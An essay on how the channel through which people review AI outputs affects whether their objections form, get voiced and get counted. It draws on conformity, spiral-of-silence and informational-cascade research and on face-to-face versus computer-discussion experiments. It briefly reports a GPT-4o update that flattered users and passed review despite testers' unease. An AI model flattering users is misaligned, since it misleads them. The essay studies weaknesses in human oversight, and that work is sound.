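# Does the Communication Channel Suppress Dissent in Human Oversight of AI Outputs?

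## What it means for a review channel to suppress an objection

Human oversight of AI means that people check an AI system's outputs or actions and have the power to correct, reject or stop them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring, which is noticing a problem, and intervening, which is acting on it. In one of their examples, a hospital tool checks head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score. A radiologist who thinks the tool is wrong can override it, and a senior radiologist can review the decisions later.

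European law is making human oversight a duty. Under the AI Act, in the July 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk systems must enable the people who oversee them to disregard, override or reverse an output and to halt the system. The rules apply to the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. But the power to override an output has little effect if the person overseeing the system disagrees with the output and keeps quiet.

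Whether reviewers keep quiet may depend on the channel, meaning the medium and rules through which they receive an output and respond to it. A radiologist reviewing a doubtful scan may well leave a different record of what she thought if she has a free-text box than if she can only choose "accept" or "escalate to head of department". The question is how far the channel itself reduces the objections that reviewers form, voice and have counted.

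### Three common channels

In a chat window, the reviewer talks to the AI system that did the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build small Python functions with a coding agent. Participants could read, edit and run the code, question the agent, and hand off the work once it passed some automatic checks. In one task, the function was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Here, a participant objects by messaging the agent, editing the code, or refusing to hand off the work.

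In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge reads the exchange and picks one. One system might argue that a contract permits early termination and the other that it does not. In its human experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) mainly measured whether people decided correctly after a debate or one of several alternatives. Choosing between two answers gives the judge no obvious way to object that both sides argued badly.

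An annotation form is the most constrained of the three. The reviewer sees an item, often with a model's proposed label, and fills in fields. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a portal where five reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements. AI judges had already flagged possible problems, and the reviewers accepted those findings or added their own marks.

Six properties vary across these channels, and also between two chat windows or two forms:

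- Anonymity, meaning whether colleagues, an employer or the AI's developer can trace an objection to the person who made it.
- Simultaneous or sequential answers. A reviewer who answers second may know what the first one said. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally forbids action on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, but the article does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer.
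- A record that others can read. A written objection can protect a reviewer when something goes wrong later. It can also embarrass her if she turns out to be mistaken.
- A default answer, which is whatever goes on file if the reviewer does nothing further. In the advertisement portal, accepting a finding copied the AI judge's category of problem onto the reviewer's own mark, and reviewers kept that category on 91% of such marks.
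- The answers on offer. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement among annotators, report that finer rating scales produce more recorded disagreement than yes-or-no labels, and that some interfaces bring out ambiguity which others hide. Length limits belong here too: in one condition of the debate experiment, people deliberated with two AI models in three turns of at most 50 words.
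- Whether the AI under review is itself the listener. In a chat window the objection goes to the system that made the mistake, which may fix it, or may defend its work, and perhaps no other person ever reads the exchange.

### Three places where an objection can disappear

An objection may never form. Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects that the automatic checks did not catch, and 43 of 71 such tasks ended with the defect still in the code. The researchers judged that participants had recognised the defect in only four of those 43. Lack of effort does not fully explain this. In 65 of the 71 tasks participants did something beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 the extra effort was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example, which would not necessarily reveal a defect like a missing refund. In five more, participants produced output that exposed the defect but misread it. Participants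 rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. An easier way to object would have done little for people who thought the code was fine. However, the researchers judged recognition from what participants did, so someone who noticed a defect and ignored it would look much like someone who never saw it.

A reviewer may have an objection and not voice it. Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, describe employees who withhold ideas, information and opinions about improving their work. The reasons are familiar from other workplaces. Donaghey, Cullinane and colleagues (2011), in *Re-conceptualising employee silence*, review studies in which employees thought that speaking up was dangerous or futile, or feared isolation because they believed they were in a minority. People who oversee AI have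 reason to suspect that speaking up is futile. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors reviewing AI interactions, the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, even after the interface was redesigned. Their doubt is a motive for silence, but we can't infer from it how many objections they withheld, if any.

In other cases, the reviewer raises an objection but it does not affect the decision. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case from the company's own release process. Before an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI launched the update, found that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing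 it within days. The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, which probably made their unease easier to outweigh.

Labelling projects also suppress objections when they combine labels by majority vote. Xu and Jurgens point out that majority voting can hide minority views, and that the true experts may be the minority on hard items. The advertisement round shows how much the outcome can depend on the number of reviewers. Its majority rule required more than half of an ad's reviewers to agree, so a lone objector lost on the 78 ads with three reviews but was the majority on the 40 ads with one.

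An objection is suppressed, in the strict sense, only when a reviewer has it and withholds it. Donaghey and colleagues report that researchers on workplace silence reserve the word "silence" for information that employees consciously hold back, as opposed to having nothing to say. This excludes reviewers who see no flaw and those who object but are outvoted. But Donaghey and colleagues also complain that this literature overemphasizes the employee's choice. Managers set agendas and design the procedures for speaking, and can thereby keep whole subjects out of discussion without anyone deciding to be silent. The same criticism applies to review forms. If an annotator thinks a medical answer is dangerous but the form asks only about grammar and tone, she may give the answer full marks with no sense of having concealed anything. Her objection is still withheld, since she holds it and has not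 stated it, but the fault lies with the channel.

The flawed output goes through in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better tests and more time help reviewers who miss the defect, and anonymity might help those who fear the reaction to an objection. Neither remedy fixes a voting rule that discards objections reviewers have already raised.

### Persuaded, or just quiet

A reviewer who stops objecting may have changed her mind or just given in, and the two look the same from the outside. Van Dyne and colleagues argue that observers are more likely to misread the motives behind silence than those behind speech.

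In a classic experiment, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) asked students to match the length of a line, aloud and in turn, after several confederates had unanimously given the wrong answer. People judging alone erred less than 1% of the time, but under this pressure 123 subjects went along with the wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices. The interviews afterwards are more useful here than the percentage, because they show that subjects' answers did not always match their beliefs. Some of those who yielded had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others right. Others yielded to avoid spoiling the results, or went along despite suspecting that the majority were just following the first speaker. Some subjects came to believe the majority but kept dissenting because they felt obliged to report what they saw.

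A person's stated answer is poor evidence of what they privately believe. Their memory is not much better, since Asch found that all the subjects who yielded underestimated how often they had conformed. His basic experiment also doesn't show which property of the channel caused the conformity, because subjects answered in public, in sequence and against a unanimous group all at once. The separation between belief and answer carries over to AI review, but Asch's 36.8% conformity rate does not.

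Persuasion can improve a review, as when a sound argument leads a reviewer to drop a mistaken objection. If the output was flawed, her change of mind makes the review worse, but this case belongs with objections that never form, because she has no objection left to withhold when she answers.

Three terms for these influences are easy to run together:

- Conformity is moving one's stated or private opinion toward that of others because they hold it. The textbook definition in Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, in *Conformity*, likewise covers behaviour, judgement and opinion, so the word alone leaves open whether anyone was persuaded.
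- Anchoring is the pull of a value or answer seen first on a later judgement. It needs no group and no respect for the source.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. Article 14 mentions it by name, as something overseers must be in a position to remain aware of.

Conformity has two sources. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) summarises the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between normative influence, the wish for acceptance and fear of rejection, and informational influence, the use of other people's answers as evidence. Normative influence appears mostly when people are observed, while informational influence can change what they privately believe. Hiding reviewers' names should therefore weaken normative influence, but it may leave informational influence unchanged if reviewers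 can still read one another's answers.

When the other party is a machine, fear of rejection seems a weaker explanation. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) cites research in which people defer to AI because they believe computation is objective and superior, which is much closer to automation bias. Social motives still play some part. According to the studies in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), normative conformity is generally weaker toward robots than toward people but can grow as the robot looks or behaves more like a human.

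In real review work, these influences occur together. Reviewers in the advertisement portal accepted 75% of the AI judge's findings about the product, but the judge's precision was only 0.46 against labels made with its findings hidden, so fewer than half of its findings matched a problem in those labels. Anchoring or automation bias could produce this gap, but it could also arise partly because the judge finds real flaws that unaided reviewers miss, so the gap doesn't measure wrongful acceptance. A second result is harder to dismiss. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than another when the findings were hidden, but marked 59% of scenes when they were shown, close to the 64% marked by colleagues on the same ads. When reviewers have all seen the same AI suggestions, their agreement is weak evidence that they reached the same view independently. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous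 Evaluation* (2026) raises this concern about scientific reviewing, citing studies of annotation and coding sessions in which seeing AI output measurably changed what people produced.

### A worked example

Suppose reviewers examine 200 flawed outputs through channel A, and equally good reviewers examine the same 200 through channel B. The numbers are invented.

| | Channel A | Channel B | B divided by A |
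|---|---|---|---|
| Private objections | 120 (60% of flawed outputs) | 90 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Voiced objections | 90 (75% of private) | 45 (50%) | 0.67 |
| Counted objections | 80 (89% of voiced) | 40 (89%) | 1.00 |
| Counted, as a share of flawed outputs | 40% | 20% | 0.50 |

The last row is the product of the three rates above it:

counted ÷ flawed = (private ÷ flawed) × (voiced ÷ private) × (counted ÷ voiced)

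The share of flawed outputs that draw a counted objection is 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.89 = 0.40 for A and 0.45 × 0.50 × 0.89 = 0.20 for B. The ratios of B's rates to A's multiply in the same way: 0.75 × 0.67 × 1.00 = 0.50. Suppression in the strict sense is only the factor of 0.67, the drop in the voicing rate. The factor of 0.75 arises because fewer reviewers had an objection in the first place. Someone who saw only the final records might attribute the whole fall to intimidation. If B's voicing rate rose to A's level and nothing else changed, B would have 60 counted objections, or 30% of the flawed outputs.

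Both channels drop one in nine voiced objections at the last step, counting, so that step doesn't contribute to the difference between them. The raw totals, ten dropped in channel A and five in channel B, are misleading because more objections were voiced in channel A.

Real data would complicate this arithmetic in two ways. First, the 90 private objections in B may not be a random subset of the 120 in A. If B's reviewers notice only the glaring flaws, their objections should be easier to voice, and the factor of 0.67 would then understate how much the channel discourages speech. Second, the table leaves out sound outputs. A channel with fewer objections of every kind might also produce fewer false alarms about good work, and checking this would require the same figures for unflawed outputs. A system's logs can supply the voiced and counted objections, but the private ones require a separate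 measurement, such as a confidential question to the reviewer.

The harm from a lost objection depends on how the judgement is used. If the output goes straight into use, the harm is local, such as a missed bleed or a member who never gets credit for a refund. If the judgement trains a model, the error can spread to outputs that no one has reviewed yet. OpenAI describes rating a model's responses with reward signals and updating the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Its April 2025 update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. That signal leaves out users who dislike an answer but click nothing. An annotator who privately rejects an answer but approves it on the form rewards the mistake.

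## What theories of group communication predict

Psychologists and economists have proposed several theories of why people in a group voice or withhold objections. One predicts that reviewers should object more freely in writing than in a meeting, but another predicts that writing can make them conform more. Most of this work predates AI systems that could hold a conversation, so the theorists had human audiences in mind.

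### Text hides status and disapproval

*Social Psychological Aspects of Computer-Mediated Communication* (Kiesler, Siegel and McGuire, 1984) sets out the reduced-social-cues account. In a meeting, people can tell who has high status from who takes the head seat, talks loudly or stares, and they can see a frown while they are still speaking. Text removes most of these signals, so high-status people have less influence and participation evens out. Writers also attend more to the message than to the audience, which loosens the usual rules of behaviour. Kiesler and colleagues therefore expected people to withhold fewer extreme opinions and groups to give minority views more consideration. In a review channel, that would mean a higher voicing rate.

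One of their examples is IBM, where employees used an internal message system for organised complaints about management, in a style far from the company's usual culture. They could not tell whether such behaviour came from the text-only form, the norms of computer enthusiasts or the lack of shared etiquette. In their experiments, members of groups that communicated by computer participated more equally and were ruder, but the data could not separate the effects of missing feedback, weaker leadership and depersonalisation.

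Predictions about present-day tools depend on why people object more freely by computer. If the reason is missing status cues, a chat that displays names, photographs and job titles should bring back some of their caution. If the reason is missing etiquette, the effect should have faded as offices developed conventions for email and chat. Kiesler and colleagues called the lack of etiquette a transient problem.

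Their account also does not imply that a group will resolve the extra objections. They describe programmers who discussed 232 issues about a new computer language by email over a year and settled about 150 before meeting in person. Most technical questions ended when somebody posted a solution, while questions of style led to quarrels that needed a mediator or a meeting. Reviewers of AI output face both technical questions, such as whether code subtracts refunds, and questions of style, such as whether an answer is too flattering.

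### Anonymity can strengthen a group's norms

The social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE) grew out of a dispute with this account. "Deindividuation" is the older idea that people lose their sense of self, and with it their restraint, when they are anonymous in a crowd. Spears and Postmes (2013), in *Group Identity, Social Influence and Collective Action Online*, reject that idea and argue that anonymity hides the differences between individuals. People who already think of themselves as a group then see themselves and one another mainly as members, and follow the group's norms more closely. This can happen to someone alone at a screen, because she knows the norms even when no one is there to enforce them.

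Both theories can explain why groups communicating by computer reached more extreme decisions in the early experiments than groups meeting in person. Kiesler and colleagues suspected that norms had weakened. According to SIDE, members define their group partly by contrast with other positions, so the group's norm can be more extreme than its members' average opinion. Conforming to that norm then makes the decision more extreme.

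The effect of anonymity depends on which identity people have in mind. In an early test, anonymity moved students toward their group's norm when the experimenters addressed them as psychology students, and away from it when the experimenters stressed individual personality. The effect also depends on the norm itself. Anonymity should reduce objections among annotators who take pride in fast, agreeable work, and increase them among testers who see themselves as professional fault-finders. Spears and Postmes also cite a finding that people who could not identify one another gave less weight to the quality of arguments and more to the prevailing norm, which would put an objector with a good argument but no allies at a disadvantage.

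Being anonymous to a powerful audience works differently from not knowing who the other group members are, because it changes the risk of punishment. In experiments by Reicher and Levine, students were more willing to endorse copying from a classmate's essay when staff could not identify them. Students tolerated this copying, but staff did not. The students did not endorse cheating in exams, which both groups disapproved of. By analogy, annotators who all think the guidelines are wrong should be more willing to say so when the project manager can't trace the complaint. Anonymity to the manager should help much less with an objection that their colleagues would also resent.

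Contact with peers can also help people dissent. Students in a later experiment gave more support to behaviour that staff would punish when they could email one another and find out how much backing they had. A reviewer who fills in a form alone cannot do this.

A form that hides annotators from one another but logs their names for the employer could therefore be a poor design. If the group's norm is to approve, the annotators feel that norm more strongly, and the employer can still identify anyone who dissents.

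### The spiral of silence

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann developed the spiral of silence theory to explain why expectations about the winner of the 1965 West German election swung sharply even though the two main parties were level in voting intentions. She proposed that people watch the climate of opinion because they fear isolation, and speak less when they think their side is outnumbered or losing ground. Others then hear that side less often, underestimate its support, and fall silent too. AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence*, a university reference page, gives the example of a staff meeting where several people doubt an initiative but nod along, each mistaking the others' silence for agreement, so the initiative appears to have unanimous support.

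Even a majority can fall silent this way. Suppose six of ten reviewers doubt an output and two of them speak up. Each of the four who stay silent knows of only three doubters, including herself, and may conclude that she is in the minority.

In Noelle-Neumann's theory, the channel matters because it controls how much reviewers can see of one another's opinions and whether colleagues can identify an objector. Reviewers who answer on a private form can't see what others think and have little reason to fear isolation. Adding a running tally would show them how others had answered without identifying anyone who objected. The theory conflicts with SIDE over an anonymous team with a strong shared identity and a habit of approving. Noelle-Neumann's reasoning implies that anonymity frees doubters to object, while SIDE predicts that it makes them conform more closely to the team's norm.

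However, her theory concerns public opinion in national politics. Reviewers may not fear isolation for pointing out a missing refund, particularly if their job is to find such faults.

### Public compliance and private conversion

The social psychologist Serge Moscovici argued that majorities tend to produce compliance, which is public agreement without private acceptance, while minorities tend to produce conversion, a private change of mind that may never show in public.

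Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, attribute the difference between majority and minority influence to what people pay attention to. Someone who disagrees with a majority compares her answer with theirs and wonders why she differs, without looking much harder at what they are judging. Later, on her own, she returns to her earlier view. A minority's answer looks wrong at first. If the minority sticks to it and seems sure, the others start checking whether it might be right, and some come to see what the minority saw. They still avoid agreeing aloud, because that would openly mark them as deviants.

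*Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known evidence, an experiment in which people judged the colour of blue slides while confederates consistently called them green. Participants said "green" 40% of the time when the confederates were a majority of four against two, 10% when they were a minority of two against four, and 1% in a control group. But in a later test of where each person drew the line between blue and green, only the people who had faced the consistent minority differed from the control group.

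Moscovici and Personnaz then tried to measure perception more directly, using the afterimage that people see once a coloured slide disappears. Among 46 students, afterimages shifted toward those of a green slide when the confederate supposedly held a minority view, but not when she supposedly held the majority view. They called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established". The supposed majority also had almost no effect on public answers, so the experiment did not test the theory's claim about compliance. Butera and colleagues review later criticism of the claimed difference between majority and minority influence.

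If Moscovici was right, an open vote understates a persistent objector's influence. She may win no visible support while some of her colleagues privately come to agree with her, and only a later confidential question would reveal it. The theory also implies a drawback to anonymity. Minorities in the slide experiments had influence when they were consistent, but almost none when they wavered. If a form pools unsigned comments, nobody can see that the same reviewer has raised the same fault ten times. A fixed pseudonym would preserve that information without revealing her name.

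### Copying earlier answers

Reviewers who feel no fear or wish to fit in may also stop objecting because other people's earlier decisions outweigh their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a point at which someone does best to follow the people ahead of her, whatever her own information suggests. One of its examples is a journal referee who learns that two other journals have rejected the paper.

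Suppose half of all outputs are flawed, and each reviewer's own inspection is correct two times in three, independently of the others. Reviewers answer in turn and see only the earlier verdicts.

1. Ann goes first and follows her own inspection.
2. Bob sees her verdict. If his inspection agrees, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two findings cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol sees two approvals. That pattern has a probability of 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9 if the output is sound and 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 if it is flawed, so the odds are 5 to 2 in favour of "sound". If her own inspection points to a flaw, the odds fall to 5 to 4. She still approves.
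4. Dan realises that Carol would have approved whatever she found, so her verdict tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

The first two reviewers therefore both approve a flawed output in 2/9 of cases (22%), and everyone after them approves it too. They both reject it in 5/9 of cases. In the remaining 2/9 they split, and the process starts again with the third reviewer. In a long queue of reviewers, 2/9 ÷ (2/9 + 5/9) = 2/7 of flawed outputs (29%) end in a cascade of approval. One reviewer working alone would wrongly approve 33%, and nine reviewers who answered separately and took a majority vote would wrongly approve only about 14%.

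Carol never formed an objection, although her inspection would have supported one, so hiding her name would change nothing. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) stress in their later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that this convergence can arise even when no one punishes those who deviate.

Letting reviewers share their evidence as well as their verdicts would help. If Carol adds a note that her own inspection found a flaw, and Dan's inspection finds one too, the odds that the output is flawed become 8 to 5, and he rejects it. Collecting every verdict before showing any would prevent the cascade altogether. So would requiring each reviewer to report her own finding, as long as she does so.

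The example assumes that all evidence is equally strong, but real evidence varies in strength. A reviewer who runs the code and sees the wrong total has much stronger evidence than 2 to 1 odds, so she should break the cascade. The danger is greater when reviewers have only a vague sense that something is off.

### When the audience is a machine

Kiesler and colleagues remarked that the computer itself can almost seem to be the audience when people write at a terminal. They quoted a university manual's warning that users sometimes forget they are addressing other people. In a one-to-one chat with an AI system, the computer is the audience, unless somebody later reads the log. Extending their account to this case suggests that reviewers will object freely, because the AI has no rank and no face to show disapproval. But Kiesler and colleagues studied people writing to other people, and reviewers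 may still hold back objections if they are polite to computers too.

The other social theories give less definite predictions. SIDE applies only if the reviewer feels she belongs to a group, and Spears and Postmes do not settle whether an AI system could be part of one. Noelle-Neumann's theory concerns the fear of being isolated from other people, so that fear may return if a manager reads the transcript. Moscovici's theory depends on whether a view comes from a majority or a minority, and a reviewer could see a single AI system as a minority of one or as a summary of what most people think.

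Cascade theory applies most easily to AI oversight, because it only requires the reviewer to treat an earlier answer as evidence. Suppose an AI system is right on 80% of items, a reviewer's inspection is right two-thirds of the time, and their errors are independent. When her inspection contradicts the AI's answer, the odds are still 2 to 1 that the AI is right. A reviewer who wants only to be correct will therefore accept every answer, including the 20% that are wrong.

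The table compares the predictions on the assumption that reviewers using the anonymous form cannot see one another's answers, and that reviewers in the sequential vote answer publicly without giving reasons. The entries for the AI chat are extrapolations, except in the cascade row.

| Theory | Anonymous form | Named group chat | Sequential vote | One-to-one chat with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
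| Reduced social cues | More objections | More than in a meeting, unless rank is visible | Depends on whether rank is visible | More objections |
| SIDE | Follows the group's norm if identity is salient; more if managers would punish objections | Weaker pull of the norm; fewer punishable objections if managers read it, though allies can help | Like the chat, with less chance to find allies | No clear prediction |
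| Spiral of silence | More objections | Fewer once objectors seem outnumbered | Fewer after early approvals | Little fear unless people read the log |
| Compliance and conversion | Private doubts surface | Doubters yield to a majority; a persistent objector wins converts who stay quiet | Doubters yield to a majority | No clear prediction |
| Informational cascades | No copying | Less copying if people share evidence | Strong copying after the first few answers | The AI's answer acts as the first vote |

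## Experiments comparing face-to-face and computer discussion

Since the 1980s, researchers have tested these predictions by having groups make similar decisions in person and by computer. Many measured how much each member said, but fewer checked whether a dissenting argument changed anyone's mind, and those who did got conflicting results.

### Participation and status

*Group processes in computer-mediated communication* (Siegel, Dubrovsky and colleagues, 1986) reports three experiments with three-person groups of students. Kiesler and colleagues had already published the main results in 1984. When groups talked by computer rather than face to face, members participated more equally, were ruder and reached more extreme decisions. In the first experiment, groups had to agree on choice dilemmas, which ask how much risk somebody should take. Each group did this once face to face, once by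 computer with names shown, and once by computer without knowing who was writing. In the computer discussions, members sat apart at terminals, and several people's messages could appear on the screen at the same time.

One person still tended to dominate the computer discussions, but less than in face-to-face meetings. Computer groups also exchanged fewer remarks and took longer to agree. Slow typing explained only part of the delay, because when the researchers had people type out remarks from the face-to-face discussions, the typing took less time than the delay. The vehemence of the arguments led the researchers to suspect that the computer groups found it harder to agree.

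In one of the other two experiments, the software made members take turns and signal when they wanted to interrupt. People disliked it, and the differences from face-to-face discussion remained. The other experiment added email, which gave people time to reflect and let them hold side discussions with part of the group. The researchers expected email to bring calmer exchanges and decisions like those made in meetings. They found less swearing and hostility than in live computer discussion, but the pattern was otherwise much the same. The differences therefore don't seem to depend on everyone typing at once.

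Equal participation is a poor measure of dissent, because a member can send as many messages as her colleagues and still agree with everything they say. Choice dilemmas also have no correct answer, so these experiments can't show whether a group ignored a sound objection.

Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna (1991), in *The Equalization Phenomenon*, studied a situation closer to a junior reviewer's. Each group had one high-status member and three low-status members, and made comparable decisions in meetings and by email. In meetings, the high-status member dominated and was more often the first to advocate a position. First advocates had more influence than those who spoke later. These inequalities were pronounced only when the decision fell within the high-status member's expertise. By email, high- and low-status members shared the role of first advocate, which the researchers had not expected,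 and influence became more equal. Speaking order could therefore matter to a junior reviewer as much as how often she speaks.

But a second team did not find this levelling. In *Participation Equality and Influence* (1993), Weisband, Schneider and Connolly expected low-status members of three-person groups to participate more equally and have more influence by computer, but they did not. In the three experiments the same researchers reported in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information* (1995), status differences persisted in both media. They suggest that status labels, and the impressions people form from them, matter more than the medium.

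*Reducing Status Effects with Computer-Mediated Communication* (Tan, Wei and colleagues, 1998) did find that status had less influence in groups that communicated by computer. This was true in matching experiments in Singapore and the United States, especially when the task was a matter of preference. So text can weaken the effect of rank, but it doesn't do so reliably.

### More dissent, less influence

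In *The Eyes Have It*, McLeod, Baron and colleagues (1997) measured how often people expressed a minority view and how much influence it had. They compared face-to-face groups with two kinds of computer group, one whose members could identify one another and one whose members were anonymous. The groups made an investment decision with a hidden profile, meaning they could find the best option only by pooling facts held by individual members.

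Swaab, Phillips and Schaerer (2016) later adapted this task in *Secret conversation opportunities facilitate minority influence in virtual groups*. In their version, four people act as a company's board and rank three firms they might buy. Three of them receive information that makes firm B look best. The fourth receives additional facts showing that firm A is best, so she enters the discussion correct but outnumbered. She is like a reviewer who has run the code and seen that it ignores refunds, while her colleagues have only read the summary.

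In the 1997 experiment, people with the minority opinion expressed their arguments most often in the anonymous computer groups, but those arguments influenced members' private opinions and the group's decision most when made face to face. McLeod and colleagues concluded that the conditions that make minority arguments easier to express may also reduce their influence.

Anonymity can't fully explain the result, because minority arguments also had less influence in the identified computer groups than face to face. Dissenters in the computer groups also don't seem to have made up the difference by persuading people who stayed quiet in public, because private opinions moved less in those groups than in the face-to-face groups.

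Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose named reviewers voice 50% of their private objections and 60% of the voiced ones affect the final decision, so 30% of all private objections do so. If anonymity raises the voicing rate to 75% but only 40% of voiced objections affect the decision, the total is still 30%. A manager who looked only at the comments would think the channel had improved.

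This arithmetic goes slightly beyond what the experiment measured. As in the earlier study, Swaab and colleagues measured expression by counting how many of her unshared facts the minority member mentioned and how often she repeated them. Someone who makes the same objection four times raises the second count without voicing any new objection.

Other experiments also found that anonymity makes people more critical. In *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*, Jessup, Connolly and Galegher studied groups that used meeting software to generate ideas. Anonymous members made more comments than named ones, were more critical and probing, and were more likely to build on other people's proposals. But generating ideas doesn't require anyone to give up a favoured answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the criticism would have changed a decision.

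Anonymous criticism may carry less weight because readers have less reason to trust it. Ho and McLeod (2008), in *Social-Psychological Influences on Opinion Expression in Face-to-Face and Computer-Mediated Communication*, cite a 2007 finding by the communication researcher Stephen Rains: people in anonymous computer meetings considered their fellow members less credible and less influential than people in identified ones did. (Their McLeod is Douglas, a different researcher from Poppy McLeod of the 1997 experiment.)

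Groups partly adapt to anonymity. McLeod (2000), in *Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making*, argues that anonymity removes some tools of persuasion and makes discussion harder to coordinate. In her experiment, anonymous groups wrote more persuasively, did more to manage the discussion and labelled one another, which gave members something like fixed pseudonyms. Anonymity had no significant effect on how many groups reached consensus.

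Text does not always cause this loss of influence, either. *Information Exchange and Use in GSS and Verbal Group Decision Making* (Dennis, Hilmer and Taylor, 1997) found nearly the opposite of *The Eyes Have It*, published the same year. It compared spoken discussion with a group support system, software that lets members of a meeting type comments to one another. When groups had a clear majority and minority, those using the software exchanged more information, made better decisions and took no longer. The software helped the minority overcome the group's inertia. But when there was no majority preference, groups using the software made worse decisions despite exchanging more information. The two teams agree that typed discussion can bring out more information, but disagree about whether groups with a dissenting minority then use it.

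A group can also lose a point when it writes up its conclusions. In *A comparative content analysis of face-to-face vs. asynchronous group decision making* (2002), groups solved a case study either orally or through a computer system that let members contribute at different times. The computer groups had broader discussions and produced more complete reports, but both kinds of group left about 15% of the issues they had discussed out of their reports. The computer reports were more complete because those groups had raised more issues. If objections in a review meeting follow the same pattern, moving the discussion to text might increase the number recorded without reducing the share left out.

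### Majorities in the United States and Singapore

Most of these experiments took place in one country, but *Computer-Mediated Communication and Majority Influence* (1998) describes matching experiments in the United States, chosen as an individualistic culture, and Singapore, chosen as a collectivistic one. Groups talked face to face without software, used computers in the same room, or used computers in separate places.

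In the United States, the majority had more influence in ordinary face-to-face discussion than in either computer setting. This difference appeared even when members using computers shared a room, so it doesn't seem to require physical distance. In Singapore, there were no corresponding differences between the three settings. However, computers reduced the influence of status in both countries. A Singaporean group might therefore defer less to its senior member when typing but still follow its majority just as closely.

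Majorities also had more influence on questions of preference than on problems with a correct answer, in both media. By analogy, a lone reviewer may have more trouble persuading colleagues that an answer is too flattering than that a calculation is wrong, and moving the discussion to chat may not reduce that difference.

In *The Impact of Individualism--Collectivism, Social Presence, and Group Diversity*, Zhang, Lowry and colleagues (2007) report a larger experiment with 183 groups at several sites. They also found that computer discussion can reduce majority influence, and that the national culture of the people in the minority affected how strongly the majority influenced the group. Members of an international review team might therefore dissent to different degrees when using the same software.

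Reducing the majority's influence does not always improve oversight. If most reviewers have correctly approved an output, a channel that weakens their influence gives a mistaken objector a better chance of prevailing.

### Willingness to speak

Counting the arguments in a discussion does not show how many opinions people kept to themselves. Ho and McLeod instead asked people how likely they were to state an opinion they held. They surveyed 352 American undergraduates, 70% of them women, about same-sex marriage. Each student read about an upcoming discussion with people who disagreed with them. The researchers gave a time and place to make the discussion believable, but never held it. They told 160 students that it would be face to face and 192 that it would be in an online chat room.

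Students rated their likelihood of stating their opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100%, at an average of 65.2% for the meeting and 72.6% for the chat room. The difference is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The setting accounted for 3.1% of the variation in willingness, much less than the 23.8% that differences in students' fear of isolation and anxiety about speaking in groups together accounted for.

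Students who feared isolation were less willing to speak, as the spiral of silence theory predicts, but this difference almost vanished in the chat condition. Anxiety about speaking in groups was the stronger deterrent, and chat did not significantly reduce its effect. The theory's other predictions had less support. Students were more willing to speak if they thought opinion was moving their way, but believing that the majority currently agreed with them made no difference.

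Ho and McLeod suggest that anonymity and missing social cues made chat less threatening, but they did not test either explanation. Chan (2018) gives a reason to suspect that being online does not by itself make speaking up less threatening. He surveyed people about their willingness to express support for a party or candidate during an election. Those who feared isolation were more likely to censor themselves and so expressed less support, both face to face and on Facebook, where friends can usually see who is posting.

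People may also speak up more or less in a discussion than they predict. In *The Role of Social Presence in Opinion Expression*, adults held real discussions, either in person or by text chat. Those who met in person felt the others' presence more strongly, and in the researchers' model this feeling was linked to talking more and giving more opinions. That suggests an advantage for meetings, the reverse of what the students predicted. Perhaps chat makes people less afraid to state an unpopular opinion but also less motivated to say anything.

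### The option of a secret message

Teams that share a chat window can often also message one another privately. Swaab and colleagues tested whether this option changes how a majority treats a dissenter. Their first experiment put 85 students at a French university into what looked like four-person groups, although software simulated the other three members. Each student belonged to the majority. The simulated dissenter then posted a fact the student had not seen, that outside consultants expected a lower return from the majority's favoured company.

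Some students could reply only in the public chat, while others could also send secret messages that nobody else would know about. Coders rated each reply from 1 to 5 for curiosity about the new fact. The average was 1.25 with only the public chat and 2.17 when secret messages were possible, even though only two students sent one.

Swaab and colleagues then ran experiments to explain the effect. With 232 American students, curiosity was highest when secret messages were possible and the minority gave new information. In a smaller French experiment, majority members felt less powerful after hearing the dissenter's fact if secret messages were possible. In an online experiment with 153 people, the effect appeared only when participants believed that the others intended to use the secret channel. The researchers infer that majority members feel less in control when colleagues may be talking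 secretly, and so pay more attention to the dissenter's fact.

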